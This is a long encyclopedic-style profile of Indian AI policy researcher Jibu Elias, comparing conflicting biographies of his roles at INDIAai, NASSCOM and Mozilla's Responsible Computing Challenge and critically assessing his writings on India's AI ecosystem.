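# Jibu Elias: career of an Indian AI ethicist and former research and content head of INDIAai

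## Education, journalism and later posts in Elias's published profiles

Jibu Elias is an Indian researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He worked as a technology journalist, then ran research and content at INDIAai, the Indian government's AI portal. Since 2023 he has worked with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. Westland Books published his book *The New Divide* in 2026. In an extract published on the news site ThePrint that August, *Intelligence is now a product. You can rent eloquence with a subscription*, Elias (2026) doubts that human-level AI is as close as the companies building it suggest.

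Elias's career involves two institutions with similar names, INDIAai and the IndiaAI Mission. INDIAai is a website of news, articles, research and learning material, which the government runs with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The IndiaAI Mission is a much larger programme that funds computing power, datasets, models and training. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, or about 104 billion rupees, over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the central government's AI programmes. At Mozilla, Elias works on the Responsible Computing Challenge (RCC), which funds universities to teach the ethics and social effects of technology within computer science.

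Almost everything on record about Elias's career comes from short biographies on the websites of employers, conference organisers and expert bodies. Elias or an employer probably supplied most of the text. The biographies are enough for an outline, but they differ on when he left INDIAai and how large a part he played in creating it.

### Education and journalism

Elias has a master's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics. He specialised in relations between China and India, according to *Jibu Elias*, his profile at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs several expert groups on AI. Only The Org's *Jibu Elias*, an entry on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists a bachelor's degree, in history from Loyola College. The entry gives no city, and more than one college has that name. None of the profiles gives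 a year for either degree.

Elias worked in journalism after, or possibly before, his London degree. The OECD credits him with "years of experience" covering emerging technologies for PCMag, a computer magazine, and the Times of India Group, the newspaper's publisher. World AI Cannes Festival's *Jibu Elias*, a speaker biography for a February 2023 conference, has nearly the same sentence. Neither profile includes start or end dates, a job title or the name of any article. The Times of India Group owns multiple publications, so its name alone does not identify where he worked.

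No signed article by Elias from either employer has been found. This proves little, because old magazine sites lose much of their archives and many technology news stories run without a byline, but it leaves the biographies as the only evidence for his reporting years. His one news byline on record is a much later opinion piece for the broadcaster NDTV, published on 30 July 2024, which argued that knowing how to code is no longer enough for people looking for work (Elias, 2024). He was already established in AI policy by then, so the piece is not evidence of his earlier reporting.

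Judging from when he worked at INDIAai, Elias's journalism appears to date mostly from before about 2018. In the blurb for the book, reproduced in The Living Library's *The New Divide*, the publisher credits him with "nearly a decade of experience" in Indian and global AI governance. Taken literally, that would put his move from journalism to AI governance earlier, in 2016 or 2017. Blurbs are rarely that precise, though, and the publisher may have included some years he spent writing about AI.

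### INDIAai, NASSCOM and Mozilla

Elias's biographies list him as head of research and content at INDIAai, though the World Economic Forum's *Jibu Elias* uses "lead" instead of "head". The OECD and the Cannes festival also list him as a senior AI researcher at NASSCOM during the same period. NASSCOM helped run INDIAai, so these may have been two titles for one job, but no biography identifies who paid his salary.

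The profiles agree much less about his role in creating the portal. The Cannes festival and the World Economic Forum don't credit him with a founding role. The OECD calls him "Chief Architect", as does *Jibu Elias*, a profile from the German business school Frankfurt School. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls him "one of the chief architects". ET Edge's *Jibu Elias*, a profile for a 2026 business summit, calls him "Co-Creator". *Jibu Elias* from Siyahi, a literary agency, describes him as the creator, and Mozilla's *Jibu Elias*, an entry in a database of people who work on AI and justice, says he "founded" the portal.

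Stimson's description of Elias as "one of" the portal's chief architects is the most believable, because a government and a trade association set the portal up together and other officials and colleagues must have been involved. "Creator" and "founder" suggest that he did it alone, and those terms come from organisations that had no part in the project. None of the biographies explains what a chief architect did. He may have planned the whole site or decided what it would publish, and the second would fit his job title better.

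Six organisations' biographies of Elias share so much wording that together they are little better evidence than one. The OECD describes him as working towards a "unified AI ecosystem in India", and the Cannes festival, the Frankfurt School, the World Economic Forum, Siyahi and Mozilla all describe the same aim, also using the word "unified". All of them except Siyahi also call him the leading expert or foremost authority on that ecosystem, but none gives any grounds.

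The end of the INDIAai post is easier to date than its beginning. Elias had probably left by March 2024, when the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific unions, academies and research councils, published the working paper *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (Castle, Denis and Samandar Eweis, 2024). Its chapter on India, by Elias and Moumita Koley, a science policy researcher at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, lists him as "Previous Chief Architect and Research & Content Head of INDIAai". He presumably approved that description, and people rarely announce that they have left a job they still hold. The same description appears in a separate copy of the chapter from February 2025, *Gaining insights into transformative technologies and their social integration* (Koley and Elias, 2025). Elias and Koley are still the contributors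 for India in the working paper's third edition (Castle, McBride and Randles, 2026).

The OECD's profile, by contrast, still listed the INDIAai post as current in February 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it. The profile does not mention Mozilla, where Elias had by then worked for more than two years, and its only dated item is a video from 30 January 2023. Someone seems to have written the text around then or earlier.

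Elias started at Mozilla in or around the first half of 2023. The Cannes biography, for a panel on 9 February 2023, lists no post at Mozilla. By 18 July, Elias was the contact for Indian universities with questions about the RCC, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge Opens Applications in India* (2022). That announcement is dated "Tuesday, July 18, 2022", but the year should be 2023, because 18 July was a Monday in 2022 and a Tuesday in 2023. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces Judges for Responsible Computing Challenge in India* (2023), from October 2023, also dates the opening of applications to "earlier this year".

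Elias seems to have worked at INDIAai for a while after becoming a senior fellow at Mozilla, since the Frankfurt School and the World Economic Forum both list the two posts together. The Forum's page has a 2024 copyright notice, but such notices often update automatically, so the year is weak evidence of when the text was written. He probably left INDIAai between the middle of 2023 and March 2024.

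According to Stimson, Elias was INDIAai's head of content and research for five years. He would have started between mid-2018 and early 2019, if the five years include any work done before the portal opened to the public. This is roughly consistent with ET Edge's date of 2018 for the co-creation of INDIAai. Both figures come from biographies, however, and may share a source.

ET Edge also says that INDIAai grew into "India's National AI Mission". Elias was already listing INDIAai as a former post by the month the Cabinet approved the Mission, so the claim can mean at most that the Mission grew out of INDIAai. It gives no reason to think that he ran any part of the funded programme. The two are easy to confuse because the Frankfurt School describes INDIAai as the government's national programme on AI, and even the chapter by Koley and Elias uses the name for a wider initiative that includes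 new research centres.

The main differences, in rough order of date where the pages have one, are these:

| Profile or list | Date | Post at INDIAai | Post at Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cannes Festival | For an event in February 2023 | Research and content head, current | None |
| Frankfurt School | Undated | Chief architect and research and content head, current | Senior fellow |
| World Economic Forum | Copyright notice of 2024 | Research and content lead, current | RCC fellow and lead for India |
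| Castle and colleagues | March 2024 | Chief architect and research and content head, previous | None |
| OECD, *Jibu Elias* | As it stood in February 2026 | Chief architect and research and content head, current | None |
| Stimson Center | As it stood in April 2026 | One of the chief architects; head for five years, past | Leads the RCC in India |
| ET Edge | As it stood in June 2026 | Co-creator, 2018 | Leads the RCC |

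The best evidence for Elias's present role is Mozilla Foundation's own team list for the *Responsible Computing Challenge* (RCC), which gave his title as "India Fellow" in August 2026. The list may be out of date, since the description under his name is close to the one from Cannes three years earlier. However, the ET Edge biography also describes him as leading the RCC "today", and it was written or revised recently, since it mentions the 2026 book.

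The title "country lead", used in The Org and Siyahi, need not conflict with "fellow". The same Mozilla list calls Ziyaad Bhorat "US and South Africa Senior Fellow" in the heading and country lead in the text below, so "fellow" seems to be the formal title and "country lead" a description of the work. Steven Azeka leads the whole Mozilla programme and Elias is responsible for the Indian part, though ET Edge and *India's AI Advantage Starts in the Classroom, Not the Cloud*, an undated interview in MIT Sloan Management Review, might suggest that Elias leads all of it.

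### Memberships and fellowships

Elias's best-supported membership is in ONE AI, the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, an advisory body of specialists from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The OECD itself lists him as a member under "Government", presumably because of INDIAai, and as a contributor to its blog, the AI Wonk. That profile is old, so it is better evidence that he joined than that he is still a member. The Cannes festival places him in the network's expert group on classification and risk, which deals with how to classify AI systems and judge the dangers of each kind. His contributions to the group are not on record.

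It is harder to confirm his work with AIGO, the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, where member and partner countries discuss AI policy. Stimson, the Frankfurt School, The Org and Siyahi all list him as a member, and the Cannes festival's "Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Policies" is probably the same body. The OECD's profile of him doesn't mention it. According to Stimson, which gives the most detail, Elias contributed to the update of the OECD AI Principles and had a place in a working group on risk and accountability.

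The Principles are intergovernmental guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the OECD adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024. Elias had left INDIAai by the time the revision came out, though the drafting would have started earlier. It is unclear in what capacity he took part, since AIGO is a meeting of countries and India is a partner of the OECD, not a member. None of the biographies names a delegation or a passage in the Principles that he helped to write. Many people comment on such texts, and Stimson's phrase, "contributed towards", could mean anything from drafting to a remark in a meeting.

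Four of the biographies put Elias on the World Economic Forum's council for AI, one of its Global Future Councils, which are groups of outside experts. Stimson's describes his membership in the past tense, while those from the Frankfurt School, The Org and Siyahi describe it as current, so his term has probably ended. The Forum's own profile of him confirms some connection, but lists only his Mozilla and INDIAai posts. None of the profiles describes what he did on the council.

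*AI and Ethics* is an academic journal published by Springer. Explore AI Ethics' *AI and Ethics* dates the journal's launch to July 2020. The journal covers the ethical, regulatory and policy implications of AI, including the misuse of published research, and its *Aims and scope* includes weaponization and bias in face recognition among its examples. Elias's title at the journal differs between profiles, as his INDIAai title does. The OECD describes him as one of the founding members of the editorial board, Stimson and others call him one of the founding editors, and The Org calls him "the founding editor".

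The OECD's version is more reliable. John MacIntyre and Larry Medsker were the journal's editors-in-chief at its launch, and they had a sizeable board. When Sorcha Lorimer, the founder of Trace, joined that board in June 2020, her company described it as an international group of experts and practitioners in AI, data ethics, privacy and data governance. Members of such boards usually advise the journal and review papers, which is a respectable role but a much smaller one than founding a journal.

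The Stimson Center fellowship is the best documented of Elias's posts outside his main jobs, at least as a programme. Stimson, a think tank, runs it with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which helps fund it. "Responsible AI" is a loose term for building and using AI with attention to fairness, transparency, accountability and harm. Fellows receive a stipend and join structured online discussions about the benefits and harms of AI in developing countries and the technical or regulatory remedies that might help. Stimson then publishes summaries of the discussions and short videos from the fellows. Its website has a profile of Elias, and The Org and ET Edge both describe him as a fellow in the present tense.

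Elias also did some teaching before he moved to Mozilla. The Cannes festival lists him on the faculty of a course on global perspectives in AI ethics, which two centres at New York University offered with the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich. His subject was the role of culture and of Eastern perspectives. Mozilla's database also lists a project on short AI qualifications with GIZ, the German development agency.

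Each of the remaining affiliations appears in only one or two biographies. Siyahi lists fellowships with the US State Department and with the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Both Siyahi and The Org list Elias as an executive fellow at Woxsen University, a private university in India, and only The Org lists him as a "Board Expert" for Fidutam, a group that campaigns for responsible technology. ET Edge mentions international roles at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that India chaired in 2022–2023, but gives no title or date for either role.

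## What programme records show about INDIAai and Mozilla's work in India

INDIAai and Mozilla have both published a good deal about their own programmes, including launch notices, anniversary releases, calls for proposals and lists of winners. This material is publicity, with the usual faults, but it gives dates and numbers that Elias's biographies lack, and in a few places it records what he did.

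### The INDIAai portal

Ravi Shankar Prasad, then India's minister for electronics and information technology, launched the portal on 30 May 2020, according to Pandey's *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad, Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal*, an article on a government website. His ministry, MeitY, had developed it with the IT industry. NASSCOM was to run it jointly with the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), part of MeitY. The site was to carry articles and research and to list start-ups, investors and colleges connected with AI in India.

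Pandey gives no budget or funder for the portal, and neither do the press releases from its first two anniversaries. The ministry and NASSCOM presumably shared the cost, perhaps with NASSCOM contributing staff instead of money.

After one year, the portal had more than 550 articles, 34 podcasts, 48 research reports and a directory of over 250 start-ups, according to the anniversary release *National AI Portal (INDIAai) celebrates its first anniversary today* (India Education Diary, 2021). A year later it had 1,151 articles, 98 reports and 281 start-ups, according to the next release, *National AI Portal celebrates its 2nd Anniversary* (Indian Bureaucracy, 2022). It added about 600 articles in that second year, or nearly 12 a week. But the totals don't separate what the staff wrote from what they collected, and NeGD later put user contributions at 15% of submissions.

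INDIAai had a modest audience for a national site in a country as large as India. About 450,000 people visited in the first two years, or roughly 600 a day, and they viewed 1.2 million pages, fewer than three each.

None of these accounts explains what a head of research and content did. Judging from the portal's output, the job probably involved commissioning and editing articles, organising panels and producing reports. By May 2022 the portal had also published a handbook on responsible AI for start-ups, a report on AI patents and *AI for Everyone*, a free booklet on the basics. Elias may have worked on all of them, but neither anniversary release mentions him. They instead quote the heads of NeGD and NASSCOM and, in 2021, MeitY's top civil servant and a founder of Infosys, the software company that was the portal's "knowledge partner". The title "chief architect" is therefore still supported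 only by biographies, though his absence from the releases doesn't mean that he did little, since press releases tend to quote the most senior people available.

NeGD and the 2022 release both describe the portal's purpose as "creating and nurturing a unified AI ecosystem", and many profiles of Elias use nearly the same phrase for his personal aim. Either the profiles borrowed the portal's official description, or Elias, as head of content, wrote both.

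### The generative AI roundtables

The fullest record of Elias's own work at INDIAai concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. The portal held three roundtables on the subject, on 31 January, 28 February and 24 April 2023, and then published a report. Elias was the report's lead author and, according to INDIAai, "mediated" the January discussion.

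Koley and Elias date the roundtable to February 2023, but the institutions they list, including the Indian Institute of Science and IBM Research India, had people on the January panel. Koley and Elias may have used the date of the write-up.

The eight January panellists, who came from universities, start-ups, law and policy groups, argued about whether generative AI can be creative. Chandra Sekhar Seelamantula, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, thought it could not, because creativity is unique to humans and a person still has to provide the first input. Abhinav Aggarwal, the founder of Fluid AI, had recently released a book written by AI and disagreed. He said that people also work from reference material, and questioned why their work is called creative when AI's is called merely generative. Emmanuel Goffi of the Global AI Ethics Institute worried more about the public, who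 he thought were lost in the complexity of the field.

The panel noted that copyright law treats derivative works as infringement and transformative works as acceptable, and that nobody had properly tested where the line falls for AI. It also wanted stricter rules on data and thought that regulation should depend on what a system is used for. The February panel discussed ethics and regulation in more detail, and the April panel discussed what India might gain economically.

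The report, *Impact, Opportunity, and Challenges of Generative AI* by Elias and Raja, followed around the middle of the year. It mentions a British consultation as still open until 21 June 2023, so they must have finished most of the text before then. It covers how the technology works, popular tools, jobs, uses in Indian industries and the rules that other governments were drafting. Much of this is compiled from figures and product descriptions published elsewhere. The report also contains some errors, such as two different years for the invention of the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

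The panellists disagreed about regulation. Jaspreet Bindra, a technology consultant, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted countries to regulate it together. Deepak Visweswaraiah, an executive at the software company Pegasystems, thought that government rules would not control it and that developers had to learn to be mindful of ethics. Elias and Raja report both opinions without choosing between them.

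They are firmer about the purpose of regulation, saying that protection against harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information has to be "non-negotiable". They add that regulators could also look at how much economic power AI gives the largest technology companies, since few others have the data and computing power to build such systems. However, they credit this part to an article that INDIAai ran in April and don't name its writer, so it is weak evidence of what Elias thought.

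The report ends with 11 recommendations from the roundtables. They include public education about AI, rules on sharing data, common global standards, self-regulation by companies, work on reducing bias, and tools for people with speech impairments or autism. The recommendations are weak partly because hardly anyone would object to them. None specifies a deadline, a cost or which Indian ministry should act, so it would be hard to tell later whether the government had adopted any of them.

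The report credits Anjali Raja as co-author and Nibedita Saha and Nivash Jeevanandam with research. Tapan Aslot, who had been on the January panel, generated the illustrations with AI. Elias led this small team, which ran a series of discussions and wrote them up, work that fits his job title. The credits don't show who wrote which pages.

### INDIAai and the IndiaAI Mission

ET Edge's *Jibu Elias* makes two doubtful claims, that Elias co-created "India AI" in 2018 and that it "grew into" the national mission.

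The portal did not exist in 2018. On 1 February 2019 Piyush Goyal, then interim finance minister, said in his budget speech that a national AI portal would be developed soon, according to Inc42's *Union Budget 2019* (2019). Officials or NASSCOM staff could have started planning it before then, so Elias's work on it could have begun in 2018.

As for the Mission, the government was already planning a national programme before the portal opened. Goyal announced one in the same speech, with a national centre for AI as its hub. In May 2021, at the portal's first anniversary, MeitY's top civil servant, Ajay Sawhney, spoke of an "AI mission that is now taking shape". He probably didn't mean the portal, which had already been running for a year. Koley and Elias themselves credit seven expert groups that MeitY set up with shaping India's AI strategy. Their example of INDIAai's part in governance is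 the generative AI roundtable.

The Mission also has its own management and money. A division of the state-run Digital India Corporation runs it, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The government itemised the budget in a parliamentary answer in December 2024 (Rajya Sabha, 2024), with lines for areas such as datasets, skills and start-up finance but none for the portal. The portal could still get money from a general line such as overheads.

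The portal and the Mission do share a website. In 2026, the IndiaAI site has one section for the portal and another for the Mission's "pillars". The Mission seems to have taken over the portal's web address and much of its name. Someone who helped build the portal could fairly say that the Mission inherited the site, but "grew into" wrongly suggests that a news and learning website became a programme that buys computing power.

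### How the Responsible Computing Challenge works

Mozilla's programme is easier to follow because it has a fixed procedure. Mozilla publishes a call for proposals, and universities apply with a plan for teaching the social side of computing. Outside judges choose the winners, and Mozilla pays the grants. The winning teachers then write the material and try it with students. Mozilla also gives teachers a playbook, case studies and lecture materials from earlier rounds.

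The Challenge began in the United States, where it had larger awards and two stages. According to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*, first-stage winners received up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot their ideas, and a later stage was meant to spread the most promising ones. The Challenge then went to Kenya, and Mozilla announced the move to India in August 2022.

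That same month the research group Digital Futures Lab finished *Landscape Analysis Responsible Computing in India* (2022), a study for Mozilla of how Indian universities teach computing. Its researchers built a database of 100 campuses with undergraduate computer science degrees, then interviewed 15 professors and 5 placement officers, who help students find jobs. The researchers found very few undergraduate courses on the social effects of computing. Most courses on the subject were for graduate students at elite institutions, and ethics courses elsewhere mainly covered professional conduct.

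Students had little reason to want such courses, because they chose subjects with jobs in mind and employers did not seem to reward this kind of knowledge, least of all for the many service jobs in which companies train graduates in batches for specific tasks. The professors were sceptical too. Some expected students to treat the courses as an easy pass, or thought many lacked the background to discuss ethics. Others feared "ethics washing", in which a course reduces social questions to adjusting an algorithm.

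The study took only 12 weeks and overlapped with the summer holidays, when staff and students were hard to reach. Its account of what students want comes largely from their teachers, so it could understate demand. The lack of courses is better established, because the researchers could check it against the campus database.

Digital Futures Lab advised Mozilla to focus on elite institutions, where teachers can introduce an elective themselves. At ordinary colleges, the parent university controls the syllabus and changes it only every few years. But the three groups of institutes that the study calls "premier" admit only roughly 5,000 computer science students a year, while Mozilla puts India's computer science graduates at about 250,000 a year. The study suggested grants of $20,000 to $25,000, based on 60 days of a teacher's time at $375 a day, and warned that a university would typically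 keep 30% of the fee.

### The Indian grants

Mozilla followed the advice on money. Its July 2023 call for proposals offered at least ten institutions up to $25,000 each from a pool of $250,000, according to Mozilla Foundation's announcement. The funds came from USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. By October, Mozilla had received 43 applications, and Mozilla Foundation (2023) named nine judges, who had a month to read them. The judges included computer scientists, company founders, a law school dean and a sociologist who studies police use of facial recognition.

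Mozilla had promised results by the end of 2023 but announced them on 11 June 2024. There were nine winners, not ten, with $25,000 each, or $225,000 in all, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India* (2024). Mozilla gave no reason for the missing tenth award. The winners were:

| Institution | What the grant was for |
|---|---|
| Marian College Kuttikkanam | A certificate in digital access for people with disabilities |
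| Indian Institute of Technology Indore | Teaching on inclusive design, low-energy computing and open-source software |
| Ashoka University | Field trips and talks on geography, sustainability and the technology industry |
| Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati | Environmental teaching material made from sound recordings in north-east India |
| Dwarkadas J. Sanghvi College of Engineering | Workshops and research projects for undergraduates from underserved communities |
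| National Institute of Technology Warangal | Computer science classes that teach language and subject together |
| Indian Institute of Information Technology Kottayam | A sociology course on fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithms |
| CHRIST (Deemed to be University) | Ethics within English and communication classes for technology students |
| Kerala University of Digital Sciences, Innovation and Technology | Modules on responsible language technology within an existing course |

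Only four of the nine belong to the groups of institutes that Digital Futures Lab recommended as targets. The judges spread the money more widely, which may reach more ordinary students but also puts some courses in institutes where, according to the study, teachers have less freedom to keep them going. Several grants funded something other than new computer science courses. The one at Dwarkadas J. Sanghvi College paid for training alongside the normal coursework, and the one at CHRIST went to the School of Humanities.

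The Indian grants were small by the programme's standards. In October 2023 Mozilla and its partners gave $2,225,000 to 15 American projects, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces 15 New Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees in the US* (2023). The average was about $148,000, nearly six times the Indian award of $25,000. Lower salaries in India narrow the gap in what the money could buy, but the Indian award still pays for little more than writing a course.

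The list of grants is good evidence that an outside panel thought nine proposals worth funding, but it can't show whether the classes ran, how many students chose them or whether anyone designed software differently afterwards. Even an existing course may attract few students. This was true of a technology ethics elective at the National Institute of Technology in Durgapur when Digital Futures Lab did its study, and the researchers attributed the low enrolment to the pandemic.

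Mozilla's figure of 15,000 students does not show how many took part in India. It first appeared in the July 2023 announcement, before any Indian university had a grant, and referred to students in the United States and Kenya. The June 2024 announcement repeats the number but describes it as global. Enrolment figures from the nine universities would be more useful, ideally alongside a comparison of students who took the courses with similar students who did not. The grants site Granted AI lists a 2026 round offering ten US universities up to $125,000 each, but the listing does not show whether the Indian courses continued.

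### The Kerala conference and the student projects

The winners met at a conference in Kerala, in southern India. Mozilla held it with USAID and the Indian Institute of Information Technology Kottayam, one of the nine winners. Mozilla Foundation gives the dates as 21 to 24 October without a year, but it was almost certainly 2024, since the Indian winners were there to present their projects. More than 100 people came, including students, officials, funders and grant winners from India, Kenya and the United States.

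The programme opened with the winners' projects, a student panel and a workshop on the future of the Challenge. On the second day, speakers compared responsible computing in the three countries, and students gave feedback in a separate session. The Kottayam institute ran the last day, which covered what responsible computing looks like in India. Mozilla names Elias as "host convener", so he clearly had an organising role. Mozilla's account reports no findings from the courses, but the grants were only four months old, so there may not have been any yet.

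Elias has pointed to student work as a sign of what the programme can do. In his interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, he described PhysioPlay, a WhatsApp tool that uses AI to simulate patient cases. Physiotherapy students work through a case step by step to practise diagnosis, which could help those who see few real patients. Another of his examples, WebEase, is a browser extension for people with dyslexia or poor eyesight. It reads web pages aloud, simplifies the text and adds visual aids.

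Both are sensible ideas for student projects and fit the programme's interest in access, but the interview includes no user numbers or test results for either. Trials with physiotherapy teachers and dyslexic readers would matter more than a good description, because a simulated patient can teach bad habits if its answers are wrong, and a simplified page can lose its meaning. Elias also didn't name the universities where the students built them. Nothing in the interview connects WebEase to Marian College's certificate in digital access, though it would suit that course.

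### Elias's part in the Mozilla programme

According to Mozilla's records, Elias answered applicants' questions in the Indian round in 2023, spoke for the programme when it announced the winners, and convened the conference. The records credit other people with most of the remaining steps. Steven Azeka led the Challenge as a whole, the judges chose the winners, and teachers at the nine universities designed the courses. Elias may also have done a great deal that Mozilla's announcements don't describe, such as finding applicants and helping the winners, because a country lead normally does this work.

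He may also have brought contacts from INDIAai. Digital Futures Lab had recommended the portal to Mozilla as a way into Indian policy discussions, and within a year Mozilla was working with Elias, the portal's head of content. Jaspreet Bindra, who compared AI to nuclear power in the INDIAai report, became one of the nine judges a few months later. Elias could well have suggested him, although Bindra was prominent enough for Mozilla to have found him on its own.

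## Views in Elias's articles, interviews and book

Until 2025, Elias wrote mostly about what India was doing well with AI, usually for organisations he already had some connection with. The publicity for his 2026 book is much gloomier and focuses on lost jobs and the power of large technology companies.

### "AI for All" and the chapter on India

The earliest dated item is *AI for All*, a four-minute video for the OECD from 30 January 2023. According to the summary on his OECD profile, *Jibu Elias*, India put social empowerment and inclusion at the centre of its AI work from the start. An article with the same title on the OECD's site makes the same case at greater length. It is probably also by Elias, since the OECD lists him as a blog contributor.

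The article contrasts India with the United States and China, which it describes as in an "arms race" over AI. It first cites India's public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity number and UPI, an instant payment system that handled nearly 6 billion transactions a month by November 2022. Neither is mainly an AI system, so they are better evidence that India can run very large digital services than that its AI is inclusive.

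The AI examples are smaller. Tamil Nadu has e-Paarvai, an app that detects cataracts where eye doctors are scarce, and Uzhavan, which lets a farmer photograph an infested crop and get a remedy by text message in Tamil. The article gives no error rates for either. It also presents two systems in Telangana as successes. One checks pensioners' identities from a photograph, and the state's police used the other to manage crowds at a cricket match and a festival. A wrong result from the first could make someone lose a pension, and the second could easily become a surveillance tool, but the article mentions neither risk. Elias was working for a government portal at the time, which may explain the omission.

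Koley and Elias's 2024 chapter for the International Science Council is more restrained. They trace "AI for All" to a 2018 strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The strategy identified healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the areas where AI could help most. The two problems they name are the difficulty of coordinating India's new AI research centres and a lack of partnerships between government and companies. They also report that NITI Aayog recommended an ethics council for each centre, but they don't say whether any centre had set one up.

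### Jobs and skills

Elias's July 2024 NDTV article, *Why Are So Many Tech Graduates In India Unemployable?*, is more critical of India, specifically its universities. He uses the term "Cliff Effect" for the steep drop in teaching quality below the top institutes. Most students attend the lower-quality institutions, where syllabuses rarely change and practical training is scarce. He cites the government's Economic Survey, which found that only about half of India's young people were employable.

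He also points to low starting pay, comparing one large company's offer of about ₹350,000 a year with an average of ₹415,000 a decade earlier. The comparison is loose because it sets a single offer against an average, and low pay could have other causes, such as a surplus of graduates.

He proposes combining computer science with other subjects. For example, a programmer who understands farming could design better tools for predicting pests, and one who understands teaching could build better learning software. He wants compulsory internships, projects, and courses in ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity and AI. He expects resistance from institutions attached to their own ways and from parents who prefer safe careers. His model is the RCC, and a note under the article discloses his job there.

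Elias's argument is weakest on employers. He predicts that AI will make them look for people with deep knowledge of a particular field, but Digital Futures Lab had found two years earlier that employers did not seem to reward knowledge of technology's social effects. These are different kinds of knowledge, and a course in agriculture may help a graduate find work when a course in ethics does not. Elias recommends both without distinguishing them, so a reader could mistake his argument for studying a particular field for an argument for studying technology's social effects.

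### Society, government and market

Elias's fullest statement on AI policy is *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, a case study for the Stimson Center, where he is a fellow. The title comes from the Hindi words for society, government and market, and Elias argues that AI serves the public best when all three work together. The study is undated but describes India's position in mid-2025, so he probably finished it around then or soon after.

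By 2020 India ranked eighth in the world for AI patent filings and third for academic publications, but little of this work became services that large numbers of people could use. Elias blames the separation between government, companies, universities and civil society. They had no shared computing power or common framework, so good projects stayed small.

Elias then argues that shared infrastructure and better coordination fixed much of this. His main example is the $1.25 billion IndiaAI Mission. He says India had more than 34,000 high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, by mid-2025. Government subsidies let start-ups, students and researchers rent one for ₹67 (about $0.78) an hour, so start-ups did not have to raise money to buy their own.

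AI Kosh, which opened in March 2025, offers more than 360 datasets and ready-made models on subjects from crops to pollution. Bhashini provides translation and speech software in at least 22 Indian languages, and developers can build it into their own services. Rajasthan uses it in an app for official registrations.

In early 2025, the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large language model in India with 4,096 subsidised chips, and it added three more companies that May. Elias treats this as a turning point from using other countries' AI to making it in India. But the companies had only just started by mid-2025, so the change was still mostly a plan.

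His last step is that India's approach can be a "blueprint" for other countries.

The first step is plausible, since research and patents often fail to reach the public. The second is only partly convincing, because the figure of 34,000 GPUs measures capacity, and Elias doesn't say how many students or small companies rented them or what they built. According to Elets eGov, a magazine on digital government, India was adding another 20,000 to 25,000 GPUs and aiming for 100,000 within a year. Fourteen private companies had built the infrastructure, and the government subsidised its use. This supports Elias's point about government and market working together, but society plays a much smaller part. Communities can contribute data to AI Kosh, and Elias mentions projects that involve visually impaired users, but he gives no example of a community group changing or stopping a government plan.

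Elias acknowledges several obstacles. Many people lack internet access or the skills to use it, and rural areas lack computing power. He also lists biased algorithms, a shortage of skilled workers, the energy needs of data centres and the difficulty of attracting foreign investment while keeping control of Indian data. He includes "fragmented collaboration" among government, universities and industry, a problem the study describes India as having largely overcome. The recovery must therefore be less complete than the study's opening pages suggest.

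The last step of Elias's argument has the least support. He names no country that has copied India's approach and does not compare it with any other country's. India has a huge domestic market and a large software industry, which most developing countries lack. Those countries could probably reuse India's open-source language tools more easily than they could copy its computing programme.

### Three claims in the case study

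Elias calls India's regulation "light-touch" but writes that the IndiaAI Mission mandates regular bias audits. Both could be true if the audits were only a condition for receiving the Mission's money or chips, but he doesn't cite a rule or name an auditor. The closest policy he lists, the Safe & Trusted AI programme, supports research on fairness and transparency tools but doesn't require anyone to use them. Later in the study, he lists regular ethical audits among the things India still needs.

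The wider record offers little support for Elias's claim about mandatory audits. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a government that had gone back and forth on regulating AI since 2022. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. The claim is best treated as unproven until someone produces a document that supports it.

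Elias writes that India's AI workforce is 2.8 times more skilled than the global average, and credits the ranking to Stanford University's AI Index. This is a misreading. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) covers "AI skill penetration", which measures how common AI skills are rather than how good people are at using them. According to IndiaAI's summary of the report, the measure uses LinkedIn data from 2015 to 2023. A score of 2.8 means that AI skills were 2.8 times as common among Indian LinkedIn members as the global average for the same occupations. For example, if AI skills made up 1% of the skills of software engineers worldwide, they would make up roughly 2.8% in India.

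The ranking also doesn't cover most Indian workers. According to the OECD's page on *LinkedIn data*, it controls for occupation, so a country can come first even if few of its people work in technology. Stanford's next report warned, according to Business Standard, that LinkedIn may underrepresent labour markets such as India's. India can therefore lead the ranking and still have the shortage of skilled workers that Elias lists among its obstacles.

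He was right about the ranking itself. India later fell to second in the 2025 report, with 2.5 against 2.6 for the United States, and returned to first in 2026 with three times the global average, according to The Australia Today's *India's women lead the world in AI skills*.

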